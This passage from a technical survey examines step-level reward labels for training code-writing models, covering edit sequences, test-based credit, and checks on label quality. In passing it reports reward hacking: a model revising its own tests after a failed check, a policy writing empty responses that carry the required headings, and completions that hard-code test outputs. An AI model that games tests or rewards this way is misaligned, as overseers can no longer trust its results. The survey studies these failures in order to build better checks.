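A substep's reward can also depend on mistakes in earlier substeps, because each substep builds on code that the model wrote earlier in the same attempt. Suppose eight attempts all contain a correct loop for repeating the improvement, but in two of them the loop calls a faulty function from the previous substep and fails its tests. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the six passing loops get about +0.54 and the other two get about −1.62, even though they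 are also correct. Running each substep's tests with reference versions of the earlier functions would prevent this.

Training raised the share of substeps Qwen3.5-9B solved on SciCode, a benchmark written by scientists, from 29.3% to 39.2%. The 39.2% is somewhat inflated because the team used SciCode scores to choose which saved version of the model to report. The main experiment compares two training algorithms that both use substep rewards, so it doesn't test whether these rewards work better than one reward for the whole problem.

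For *SciWalker*, a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the problem statements, reference solutions and tests, and then reviewed their quality. As a safeguard, the model solved each problem twice, once with basic numerical operations and once with established scientific libraries, and a program checked that the results agreed. But if the model misread "at least *x*" as "greater than *x*", both solutions could contain the same mistake, and the tests would reject a correct function. The model could also revise the tests when a check failed. In the curve-fitting problem, it changed one during the first of three rounds of repair.

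Tests are even harder to supply for a function that a model has just invented. For *ProgramBench*, Yang and colleagues had an AI agent write tests for whole programs, and a trivially wrong program passed 18.5% of them on average. An automatic check for weak tests reduced this to 3.7%. The agent could find the expected outputs by running the original program, but a new helper has no original to run, so someone has to work out the right outputs from its contract. If the model that wrote the helper also does this, it may repeat its misunderstanding. Tests are easier to supply in an existing project, where people have often already written both the functions and their tests, and the model's task is to change some of the code.

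## Edits as the unit

An edit turns one whole program into another. A labeller can run the same tests on both programs and use the change in the number of tests passed as the label.

In the exam program from the previous section, changing `<` to `<=` on line 5 of the helper `split` corrects the count. If one test covers the case, the edit gets +1. The same edit to `first_at_least`, whose contract requires the search with `<`, would get −1 because it would break a test that searches for 5. When an edit is scored, the later code already exists, so the tests can run without a policy finishing the program first, and a labeller doesn't have to guess what that code will need, as they did with lines.

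### How large an edit has to be

Suppose a programmer converts a correct closed search to the half-open convention. This changes the starting value on line 2, the comparison on line 3 and the update on line 8. One test searches [1, 3, 5] for 3 and should return 1, and the other searches the same list for 7 and should return 3. The table shows the test results when the programmer changes one line at a time and runs both tests after each change.

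| Lines changed so far | Search for 3 | Search for 7 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | returns 1 | returns 3 | 2 |
| 2 | returns 1 | crashes | 1 |
| 3 | returns 0 | returns 2 | 0 |
| 8 | never stops | returns 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | returns 0 | returns 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 8 | never stops | crashes | 0 |
| 3 and 8 | returns 1 | returns 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3 and 8 | returns 1 | returns 3 | 2 |

Both complete searches pass, but every mixture fails at least one test. The change to line 3 gets −2 if the programmer makes it first, 0 if second and +2 if last. The three labels always add up to zero because the conversion starts and ends with two tests passed, but the label each line gets depends only on the order in which the programmer makes the changes.

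If the programmer changes all three lines in one edit, the program is never broken and the label is 0. So whether the label makes sense depends on the size of the edit. A single line is too small a unit here because the decision about the interval covers three lines.

The zero is accurate but not very informative. The conversion may have been worth doing, but it scores the same as renaming a variable or introducing a fault that no test covers. The benefits of refactoring often appear only later. Suppose a project contains three copies of the search, all with the same fault. One edit replaces the copies with calls to a single function and gets 0. The next edit corrects one character in that function and gets +3 because three tests start to pass, although without the first edit it would have fixed only one copy.

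Making edits larger doesn't solve this in general. The largest possible edit goes from an empty file to the finished program, and its label is an outcome label.

### Cutting a finished program into edits

One way to choose a size is to require that the program be in reasonable order after every edit. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, did this with a linter, a tool that looks for errors such as undefined variables without running the code. Their algorithm, LintSeq, turns any finished program into a sequence of edits by working backwards:

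1. Delete a random line.
2. Run the linter on the rest and delete whatever lines now cause errors, repeating until there are no new ones.
3. Save the result, and go back to the first step until the file is empty.
4. Reverse the saved versions, and express each one as an insertion into the version before it.

Suppose the first deletion removes line 4 of the half-open search, which defines `mid`. Lines 5, 6 and 8 use `mid`, so they must be deleted too. Lines 3 and 7 then have nothing to control, so only lines 1, 2 and 9 remain. In the reversed sequence, a single edit therefore adds the whole loop.

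Every intermediate program has exactly the same linter errors as the original, usually none, but it can still be incorrect. A program with only lines 1, 2 and 9 returns 0 for every input. If the first deletion had removed line 5 instead, a loop containing only line 4 could have remained, and it would run forever on any non-empty array. The edits also don't quite match the decisions behind the program. A linter detects that `mid` is undefined, but not that `len(a)` on line 2 commits the loop to a half-open interval, so the starting value and the loop can still end up in different edits.

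Piterbarg and colleagues used LintSeq, which doesn't label the edits, to rewrite about 89,000 training programs as edit sequences. They then compared models trained on these sequences with models trained on the original programs. On HumanEval, pass@1 rose from 9.1% to 12.8% for a model with 150 million parameters and from 11.3% to 13.4% for one with 400 million. The standard errors are as large as 2.6 points, so neither gain is convincing alone. But both models also improved on MBPP, and four larger models gained an average of 2.3 points on HumanEval.

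In the more relevant experiment, Piterbarg and colleagues replaced the linter with random deletion of sets of lines, which gave about the same number of edits per program. With sampling settings that produce more varied programs, HumanEval scores fell from 6.4% to 4.5% for the smaller model and from 8.4% to 6.0% for the larger, and MBPP scores fell by about a quarter. So at least for these tiny models, performance depended on how programs were divided into edits. This is better evidence about step boundaries than most of the work on process reward models provides, although it concerns what a model learns to imitate, not what a label measures.

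### Edits that people made

Real projects already contain edits, saved as commits with short messages. Piterbarg and colleagues chose not to rely on these commits, noting that programmers may not write or reason about code at the granularity at which they save it. Others who train on commits have had to clean them up. *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits via Interleaving Neural-based Induction and Tool-based Deduction* (2026), for example, discards commits whose messages are vague or describe several intentions, such as adding a feature while fixing an unrelated bug.

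Recordings of editing sessions are finer-grained, but they can also mix edits from different tasks. *NES* (2025) trains a model to suggest a developer's next edit, and its training data had to account for developers who finish one task and immediately start another. It trained the model to suggest nothing where a filter judged the next edit unrelated to the previous ones. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) kept only the first ten minutes of each editing history so that all the edits would belong to the same task.

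The largest collection, described in *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (Ross, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), comes from nine years of student data from Pencil Code, a website for learning to program. Each trace contains a student's program as it was at every run, so the student chose the boundaries between edits. The researchers trained one small model on these traces and another on artificial sequences built from the students' final programs with a method like LintSeq's.

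Both models then received a student's program that failed to run and had to continue from there. The model trained on real traces reached a program that ran in 60% to 64% of cases, and the other did so in 39% to 45%. Since LintSeq only inserts lines, one might blame the missing deletions. But a third model, trained on artificial sequences that could also delete lines anywhere, managed only 40% to 41%. Ross and colleagues think that artificial edits treat all lines alike, whereas students' mistakes cluster in certain parts of a program. (These programs only had to run, which is less than being correct.)

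The traces also contain what the team calls goal backtracking, where an edit moves the program further from its final version. Labeling all such edits negative could penalize useful ones. If a student adds a line to print `lo` and `hi`, sees the mistake and later removes the line, adding it counts as backtracking, even though it may have been the most useful edit in the trace.

### Rewards from tests that change

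*CodeLift*, by Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), is the closest current work to using the change in tests passed as a label. It trains agents that fix reported problems in existing projects. The agents read files, edit them and run their own tests as they work. CodeLift saves the project's state after each of these test runs and later runs hidden tests on the saved versions. It keeps a version as a boundary only if the hidden test results have changed since the last one.

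Edits that change no result therefore join the slice that ends at the next change in results, and everything in a slice gets the same credit. In the example with three copies of the search, the refactoring and the correction would get the same credit, which seems right. But the method depends on agents testing at sensible moments. If an agent ran its tests after each line of the conversion to a half-open search, the broken programs in the table could all become slice boundaries.

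The credit isn't simply the change in the score. If *S* is the weighted share of hidden tests that the project passes at the end of a slice, and *b* is the average final score of the other attempts at the same problem, then

credit = *S* − *b*.

Suppose *b* is 0.5, one slice brings the project's score to 0.8, and the next lowers it to 0.6. The two slices get +0.3 and +0.1, so the agent receives positive credit for the second slice even though it made the project worse. This happens because the credit, like the line scores in earlier experiments, measures the state reached. Labels based on the change would give the second slice −0.2.

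Xu and colleagues separated the effect of the slices from the effect of weighting the tests. The figures below are pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified and on the Python problems of SWE-bench Pro, which involve more complex changes across several files.

| Reward | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail for the final version | 34.6 | 16.5 |
| Weighted tests, final version only | 35.8 | 19.9 |
| Weighted tests with slices | 38.3 | 20.2 |

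The slices added 2.5 points on one benchmark and 0.3 on the other. With a different way of scoring the tests, they added 1.1 and 2.4. All the training runs used the same random seed, so the individual differences may not be reliable, but all four are positive.

The weights are necessary because most tests in an existing project check things that already work. With a plain count of tests passed, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for making progress. Final versions that left the pass rate unchanged received 58.3% of the positive credit, and the agent's performance soon collapsed. CodeLift reduces this effect by grouping tests that fail on the same versions and giving more weight to groups that few versions pass.

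*CROCODIL* (2026) handles the same imbalance more simply when it rewards a single edit to a function. The part of the reward that comes from running the code is 0.2 if the code builds, plus 0.4 times the pass rate on tests that passed before the edit, plus 0.4 times the pass rate on tests that failed before it. An edit that adds all the new behaviour but breaks half of the old earns 0.8. The formula still gives a high reward, 0.6, for an edit that does nothing, but the number of old tests no longer affects the result.

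A plain count of passed tests is also a misleading reward when a model rewrites a whole program at each turn. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that for 53% of their training problems, over 90% of the tests were ones the model usually passed already. When they rewarded each draft only by its pass rate, the model solved 29.4% of a set of Codeforces programming contest problems, compared with 31.6% under an ordinary pass-or-fail reward. Giving more weight to hard tests and combining the draft scores with the final result raised the solve rate to 40.4%.

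Some edits are useful without changing whether the program passes, and adding a test is the clearest case. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) label each added test by whether the test suite still runs, whether it executes more of the code, and whether it catches more planted faults. Consider a suite for the half-open search that only searches for 10 in [2, 5, 5, 9]. Adding a test that searches for 5 would execute line 8 for the first time and catch the faulty `<=` on line 5. This edit would get a positive label on all three counts, although the search hasn't changed. The team also trained models to predict the labels without running any code, and the best reached an average F1 score of 0.69.

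Rewarding the form of an edit is riskier. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that a bonus for answers with several separate changes made the model worse, and attributes this to reward hacking. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) instead penalizes large edits, but only among correct repairs to programs that the model already fixes often enough. This preference is reasonable because code reviewers often want small repairs, but the smallest repair doesn't necessarily show where the mistake was.

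### When each step is a whole draft

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2024) use a much larger edit in *Reasoning Through Execution*. In their method, ORPS, each step is a round of reasoning, writing a program and running it. The model then criticizes and scores its own attempt, and ORPS combines this score with one from the run. It keeps the best few attempts and continues from each. Because a round can replace the whole program, the model can switch from one algorithm to another without passing through a broken mixture of the two.

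The score from the run includes speed, length and complexity as well as tests passed, so a refactoring that makes a correct program faster or simpler earns some reward. But someone has to decide how to weight these measures, and a change that only prepares for later work would still earn nothing.

ORPS doesn't train a process reward model. On LBPP, a set of 162 difficult programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 40.1% with ordinary step-by-step prompting, 53.1% with best-of-N and 59.9% with ORPS, using tests the model wrote. ORPS's result fell to 43.8% without running the programs, a much larger drop than without the reasoning (55.6%).

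The paper also reports that scoring whole rounds works far better than scoring single lines, which solved at most 38.3% of problems. These were lines of the model's reasoning, so the result is not direct evidence against using lines of code as steps. The scores for whole rounds also drew on a finished program and its test results, so the experiment mainly confirms that running a program is informative.

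### Errors that a model can always undo

When every step produces a whole program, the next step can throw it away. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues base their method, μCode, on this observation in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025). They call code generation "one-step recoverable", meaning that a correct program can be reached from any state in a single turn. They argue that whether a program is correct depends only on the problem, so a perfect policy can ignore all its earlier drafts and write a correct program at any turn.

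If *R*(*x*, *y*) is 1 when program *y* solves problem *x* and 0 otherwise, they write the advantage of submitting *y* as

*A*(*y*) = *R*(*x*, *y*) − the largest *R*(*x*, *y*′) over all programs *y*′.

For any solvable problem, this is 0 for a correct program and −1 for any incorrect one. A search with one wrong comparison gets −1, and so does an empty file.

If a later edit can fix any draft, no edit makes success impossible, so a bad step can't be defined as one that does. Nearly the same is true of lines, since a later line can usually repair an earlier mistake, but not after the program has returned a wrong value. An edit can fix even that by deleting the return statement. We can still label whether each draft is correct, but that is an outcome label given once per turn.

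μCode makes use of this. It trains a second model to score programs without looking at earlier drafts, picks the highest-scoring program for each problem, and trains the first model to write that program whatever draft came before. Compared with training on the model's own successful attempts, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on MBPP from 57.7% to 62.3% but lowered it on HumanEval from 59.8% to 57.9%. Jain and colleagues used only 374 short training problems. For programs that short, rewriting everything in one turn is realistic. It is much less so for a large project, where a model can undo its last edit in one turn but can't write the whole system again.

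Real policies aren't perfect even on short programs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume one-step recoverability in the theory for *COBALT*, but acknowledge that a model may fail to recover in one turn if it has misunderstood the problem or received misleading feedback. For training, they keep only attempts in which the model wrote at least one correct program within three turns. They also grouped test problems by how often the model succeeded in this way across 16 attempts. The trained model solved 7.9% of the problems with a success rate below a quarter and 92.6% of those with a rate above three quarters.

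A bad edit could then mean one that makes it harder for a particular model to finish. This is sensible to measure, but it is again the value of a state under a policy.

Incorrect tests can also lead a model to make a program worse. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two of the tests that models could see. Models then often turned correct programs into wrong ones, usually by reinterpreting the problem. Over eight turns, the share of problems solved by a model trained with COBALT fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. When the training data included such misleading feedback, the model improved over the eight turns and reached 50.5%, though it did slightly worse on an ordinary benchmark.

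A label based on the change in the number of tests passed would reward the harmful edits. If someone swapped the expected outputs of the two tests in the conversion example, a correct search would fail both, and replacing it with `return 1` would earn +1.

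## Is code the best testbed for checking step labels?

Code might be the best place to check step labels, even if it has no natural steps, because it's much easier to show that a label on code is wrong than a label on a line of informal mathematics. For example, if someone swaps the expected outputs of two tests, a label based on those tests is wrong. Anyone can show this by running the correct search and comparing its results with the problem statement.

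The claim that code is the best testbed for checking step labels requires only that people can check labels on pieces of a program more easily and conclusively than labels on other kinds of work. Those pieces, whether lines, functions or anything else, don't have to be steps of reasoning. If labels on code are easier to check in this way, a labelling method that fails on programs would be a poor choice for work that is harder to check.

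The argument for code is that tests judge a finished program with little effort, anyone can replace a suspect piece and run the program again, and an experimenter can plant a fault in a known place. Replacing a piece is easier in a program than in a calculation. When the baker's middle line wrongly gave 37, someone had to correct it and then redo the multiplication below it. If the lines had been `left = 82 - 45` and `income = left * 2`, changing 82 to 72 would have been enough, because the computer redoes the second line. Lines of code are easy to replace because they are instructions, which is also why they are hard to call true or false.

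### Planting a fault

An experimenter can plant a fault by changing one line of a program that passes its tests and confirming that a test now fails. A labeller then receives the changed program without the original, and the experimenter checks whether the first negative label falls on the changed line. Some programs should stay unchanged, because otherwise a labeller that always marks some line as wrong would score too well.

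Running the tests first matters because some changes are harmless. If line 4 of the half-open search becomes `mid = lo`, the program checks elements one at a time from the left. This is slow, but the answers are still correct, so a negative label would be wrong unless the specification limits the running time.

Suppose the experimenter instead changes line 2 to start `hi` at `len(a) - 1`. A person reading the finished program might well mark line 2 as wrong. Labels based on completions sampled from a capable policy would first turn negative at line 9, where the program can no longer be completed correctly. The check shows that these labels don't locate the change, but not that they misjudge whether the program can still be completed correctly.

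Planted faults also differ from real ones. A planted fault is usually one local change to an otherwise consistent program. A model may instead overlook a requirement, which leaves no line to mark, or misread the problem, which affects every line. A PRM trained on rewritten lines, like that of Ye and colleagues, might do well on planted faults and badly on real ones. Real bugs with known repairs are a fairer test, although each repair shows only one place where someone could have fixed the program.

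### Drawing more completions

Another check applies only to sampled labels. The experimenter takes prefixes already labeled from, say, 20 completions each, draws 1,000 more for each prefix and counts how many labels change.

The earlier policy writes the closed loop 99% of the time, so with 20 completions, `lo, hi = 0, len(a)` gets a negative label 82% of the time. With 1,000 completions, the chance of at least one working program is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%, so the label is almost always positive. More completions also make soft labels more precise. For a prefix with a value of 0.5, the standard error falls from about 0.18 with eight completions to 0.016 with 1,000.

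The experimenter could also switch to a stronger policy. Ding and colleagues attribute most misjudged steps in mathematics to the limits of the completing model, so a stronger one should expose errors that more samples from the same model would miss.

But this check only compares one estimate of value with a better one, so it can't show whether the line is correct. If the labels are meant to train a weaker policy, a disagreement with the stronger policy's estimate may not be an error.

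Completions can also pass the tests without solving the problem. If the only tests search [2, 5, 5, 9] for 5 and for 10, the line `return 1 if x == 5 else 4` passes both, so a policy that writes it can earn a positive label for almost any prefix. Tests the policy has never seen would expose this. The check isn't unique to code either, since we can also draw more completions of a math solution and compare their final answers.

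### Replacing only the blamed unit

If one unit is to blame for a failure, replacing only that unit with a better version should make the program pass its tests. An experimenter can have a person or a model write several replacements for the blamed unit and run the tests on each. For comparison, the experimenter should try the same number of replacements for units that the labels didn't blame.

When the half-open search with `len(a) - 1` on line 2 searches the one-element array [1] for 7, it returns 0 instead of 1. Line 2 sets both `lo` and `hi` to 0, so the loop body on lines 4 to 8 never runs. No change to those lines can fix the result, so this single run refutes any label that attributes the error solely to one of them.

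The remaining lines are harder to separate. Changing line 2 repairs the program, and so does the clumsy version of line 9 given earlier. Another repair changes only line 3, so that the loop examines the last undecided element:

```
3      while lo < hi or (lo == hi and a[lo] < x):
```

Three labellers could therefore blame three different lines, and all of them would pass the check.

A replacement line can also redo the whole search. If line 9 becomes `return sum(v < x for v in a)`, it counts the elements smaller than *x*, which gives the right answer for any array in ascending order. Because this line ignores `lo` and `hi`, it "repairs" every faulty search that reaches it, and a labeller who always blamed the return statement would appear very accurate. The comparison with unblamed units would reveal the problem, because line 9 would be repairable whatever the fault was.

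### Testing a component against its contract

If a function has a contract, a tester can check the function without a policy or a reference solution. For `first_at_least`, the tester can turn the docstring into a short program that takes the array, *x* and the result, and checks each guarantee.

For small inputs, the tester can try every case. There are 20 ascending arrays with at most three elements, each 1, 2 or 3. Searching each array for 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 80 cases. The half-open and closed versions pass all of them. The half-open loop that starts from `len(a) - 1` fails in the 31 cases where the array isn't empty and every element is smaller than *x*. The half-open search with the faulty `<=` fails in the 30 cases where *x* occurs in the array. A negative label on either failing function is therefore justified, whatever program it belongs to.

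Passing 80 cases doesn't prove that a function is right for longer arrays. It also doesn't show that the contract suits the program, as in the exam program that misused `split`. A model may also write a bad contract. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark in which models write programs together with specifications and proofs, includes a model-written assumption that a number *k* is smaller than the count of distinct elements, although the two may be equal. If the binary search's docstring assumed that at least one element was large enough, the search that starts from `len(a) - 1` would meet its contract.

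This check works for functions, but it works for lines only if someone has written an assertion to go with them. Most plan steps contain nothing a computer could run.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Informal mathematics offers less protection than code against lucky results, because a final answer checks a rule on only one case, while a program can be tested on many inputs. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the step is invalid. A program that simplified fractions this way would pass a test on 16/64 but fail on 13/36, which it would turn into 1/6.

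In *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues report errors in 18.8% of the MATH solutions that reached the correct answer and 32.2% of the OlympiadBench solutions that did. The first three experts agreed on the location of the error in only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues show why it matters to check labels directly. They compared PRMs trained on different labels, measuring both how well each PRM found the first error and how well it selected from eight solutions.

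| Source of the training labels | Accuracy of the selected solutions | F1 for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model acting as judge | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two measures rank the sources in opposite orders. The differences in selection are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2, slightly better than any of the PRMs. But someone who looked only at selection would have chosen the labels that were worst at finding errors. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on sampled labels found the first error in 12.1% of the faulty solutions and accepted 54.4% of the correct ones.

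Zhang and colleagues explain that when a policy often reaches right answers through flawed steps, judging a PRM by the final answers of the responses it selects gives it a higher score for tolerating those steps. Most of the code experiments in earlier sections measured only how many problems a model solved, so they can't show whether the step labels were right.

### A study that had people check its labels

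An exception is *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* by Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Their model receives a programming problem and an incorrect program, and has to write a test that reveals the bug. It first describes the bug, then chooses an input, then predicts the correct output. The steps are these three stages of reasoning in prose, not lines of code.

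For the binary search with the faulty `<=`, a good test would search [2, 5, 5, 9] for 5 and expect 1. Searching for 10 and expecting 4 wouldn't reveal the bug. Searching for 5 and expecting 2 would reveal it, but the expected output would be wrong. A computer can check both the choice of input and the predicted output directly by running the faulty program and a correct one, but a reader has to check the description of the bug.

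The team sampled eight completions after each stage. Each stage after the first usually got a positive label if the success rate was at least 90% of what it had been before that stage. A language model then judged the same stages, and the team kept an attempt only if its labels matched the sampling-based ones on every stage, which left about 23,100 of 55,200 attempts. On a separate set of 150 attempts, people checked 450 labels and corrected 46, or about 10%.

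The trained PRM matched the corrected labels 77.1% of the time. The reported precision and recall imply that about 57% of those labels were positive, so a scorer that approved every step would have matched them that often. The PRM clearly did better than that, but it was still wrong on more than one step in five. Its real accuracy may be a little lower, because the people correcting the labels started from existing ones and may have left some doubtful ones unchanged.

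The PRM helped when each stage received its own score. On 437 tasks, 27.7% of the tests succeeded, compared with 25.2% when training used only the final result. Combining the same scores into one number per attempt gave at most 26.8%, about four tasks fewer than keeping them separate.

These gains depended on counting the PRM's scores only for successful tests. When the scores always counted, success fell to 23.3%, lower than without a PRM. Gan and colleagues show a response from that run that has the required headings but almost nothing under them. Checking labels on ordinary responses can't show how a PRM will score the strange ones that a policy learns to produce during training.

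### Steps of running a program

In *StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an interpreter rather than people checks the steps. A model reads a finished program and an input, then predicts the values of variables at several points before predicting the output. Print statements at those points supply the true values when the program runs.

CodeReasoner-7B, an earlier model trained on final results, predicted 85.6% of outputs correctly but only 63.5% of intermediate values. A model of the same size trained with rewards for the intermediate values reached 91.6% on outputs and 80.7% on intermediate values. So right answers from wrong steps are common here too, but running the program once is enough to find them.

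To keep the output short, Wang and colleagues put no print statements inside loops. In the binary search, this leaves only the starting values, the values after the loop and the result to check, so the comparisons go unchecked. *ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead takes questions from the full record of a run, such as which statement comes next or what value a variable will have. Searching [2, 5, 5, 9] for 5 executes 15 statements if `else` doesn't count as one. Line 5 runs three times, and its comparison is false, false and then true.

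Lines are natural steps of running a program. A prediction such as "Line 8 runs next and sets `hi` to 2" is right or wrong as soon as a model makes it, a computer can check it, and the first wrong prediction often explains a wrong final one. But running a program involves no decisions, because the program and its input determine everything that happens.

Labels on a model's predictions of what a program does when run can't replace labels on the steps of writing it, because they show whether the model understands the code it was given, not whether that code is correct. If line 5 contains a faulty `<=`, a model can correctly predict every value in the run and get only positive labels, even though the program is wrong.

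Understanding code may still help a model write it. Tang and colleagues gave several models the same final training on unit tests. The one that had first learned to predict intermediate steps averaged 57.1% on code-writing benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for one that had learned to predict only inputs and outputs.

### How far to trust the tests

Most of these checks are only as reliable as the tests they rely on. EvalPlus is a project that adds tests to HumanEval and MBPP. Tang and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter starting model scored 83.5% on MBPP with the original tests and 71.7% with the stricter EvalPlus tests. About one in seven of the programs that passed the original tests therefore failed the stricter ones.

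Official contest tests are better but also incomplete. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a problem statement and one correct solution, and had them write difficult tests. They counted a submission as faulty only if it failed on a valid input for which independent accepted solutions agreed on a different output. Among 20,375 programs that the contest site AtCoder had accepted, one agent found 589 faulty ones, and five agents together found 906, or about 4%.

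This took care. The researchers withdrew 125 of the first agent's findings after comparing them with additional accepted solutions. Of those, 123 came from a single problem where the original reference solutions were the outliers.

Stricter tests can also be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that a weak set of tests had rewarded but extra tests had rejected. As the audit's rules became stricter, the share it confirmed as wrong fell from 69% to 48%. In other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs or assumed a different convention. *AuraForge* (2026) found that human-written security tests rejected 12.7% of secure programs on 82 tasks, while generated tests rejected 3.1%. These errors usually occurred because a test required one particular value when a correct program could produce another.

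Tests can also be broken in more basic ways. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports that the MBPP tests released with a set of buggy programs defined a checking function but never called it, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 with bugs. In the same release, 35 of 40 buggy programs from another collection, QuixBugs, also passed their tests, and a few programs labeled buggy were correct.

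Planting faults in the uncalled function would have exposed the problem, because none of them would have made a test fail. An experimenter should therefore try the tests on programs known to be right and wrong before using them to judge labels. This won't help if the specification is unclear. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) found that problem statements often don't determine what the hidden tests require. A failed test may then not show that a program, or the label on it, is wrong.

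Watching for crashes cannot replace tests with expected results. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, where software breaks the unstated rules for how it should behave, rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. The search with `<=` has such a bug.

### Formal proof as a rival

Formal proof is the strongest alternative to code. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, a computer checks that every step follows the rules of logic, so a label that means "this step is valid" needs no tests and can't be right by luck. Lean is probably the better choice for anyone who only wants to know whether a labeller recognizes invalid steps.

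A valid step may still not help finish a proof. To prove that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*, a model might propose to show that *n*² and *n* are both even, since the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean accepts this step, but both new goals are false when *n* is 1, and this counterexample shows that the step was a bad choice. Often, though, a bad step leaves a goal that is true but much harder to prove. A labeller then has to estimate the chance of finishing the proof, as with sampled labels for code.

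Size is no longer much of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Each theorem resembles a function whose contract a computer has checked, so every one could have a reliable label for validity. Those labels would not show which theorems were good choices. An experimenter could delete a theorem to see whether the rest of the proof still works, but a theorem that the proof uses may still have been a detour.

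Code seems better than Lean for confirming negative labels on finished programs, functions and edits, because one failed test with a correct expected output proves that a program is wrong. Passing tests still leave some doubt that a program is right. Lean seems better for confirming that a step is valid, because an accepted proof leaves no doubt about the statement it proves, although a failed attempt doesn't show that the statement is false. Neither offers an easy way to confirm that a line in an unfinished program was the right one to write.

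Proofs about software can combine these strengths. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started with fuzz tests, which try to make a library fail by feeding it many generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such tests for all inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They show that the test programs exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

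OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines and that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. A proof attempt of this kind would fail on the binary search that reads past the end of the array but succeed on the one with `<=`, because that program never crashes.

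Ruling out the `<=` requires proving the full contract, and the value of that proof depends on what the contract states. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) warns that a proof checker may accept a program whose contract requires nothing of interest. It proposes rejecting any contract that mentions no definition from a separate specification. But it acknowledges that this wouldn't catch a definition that is always true, so someone still has to compare the contract with what the program is supposed to do.
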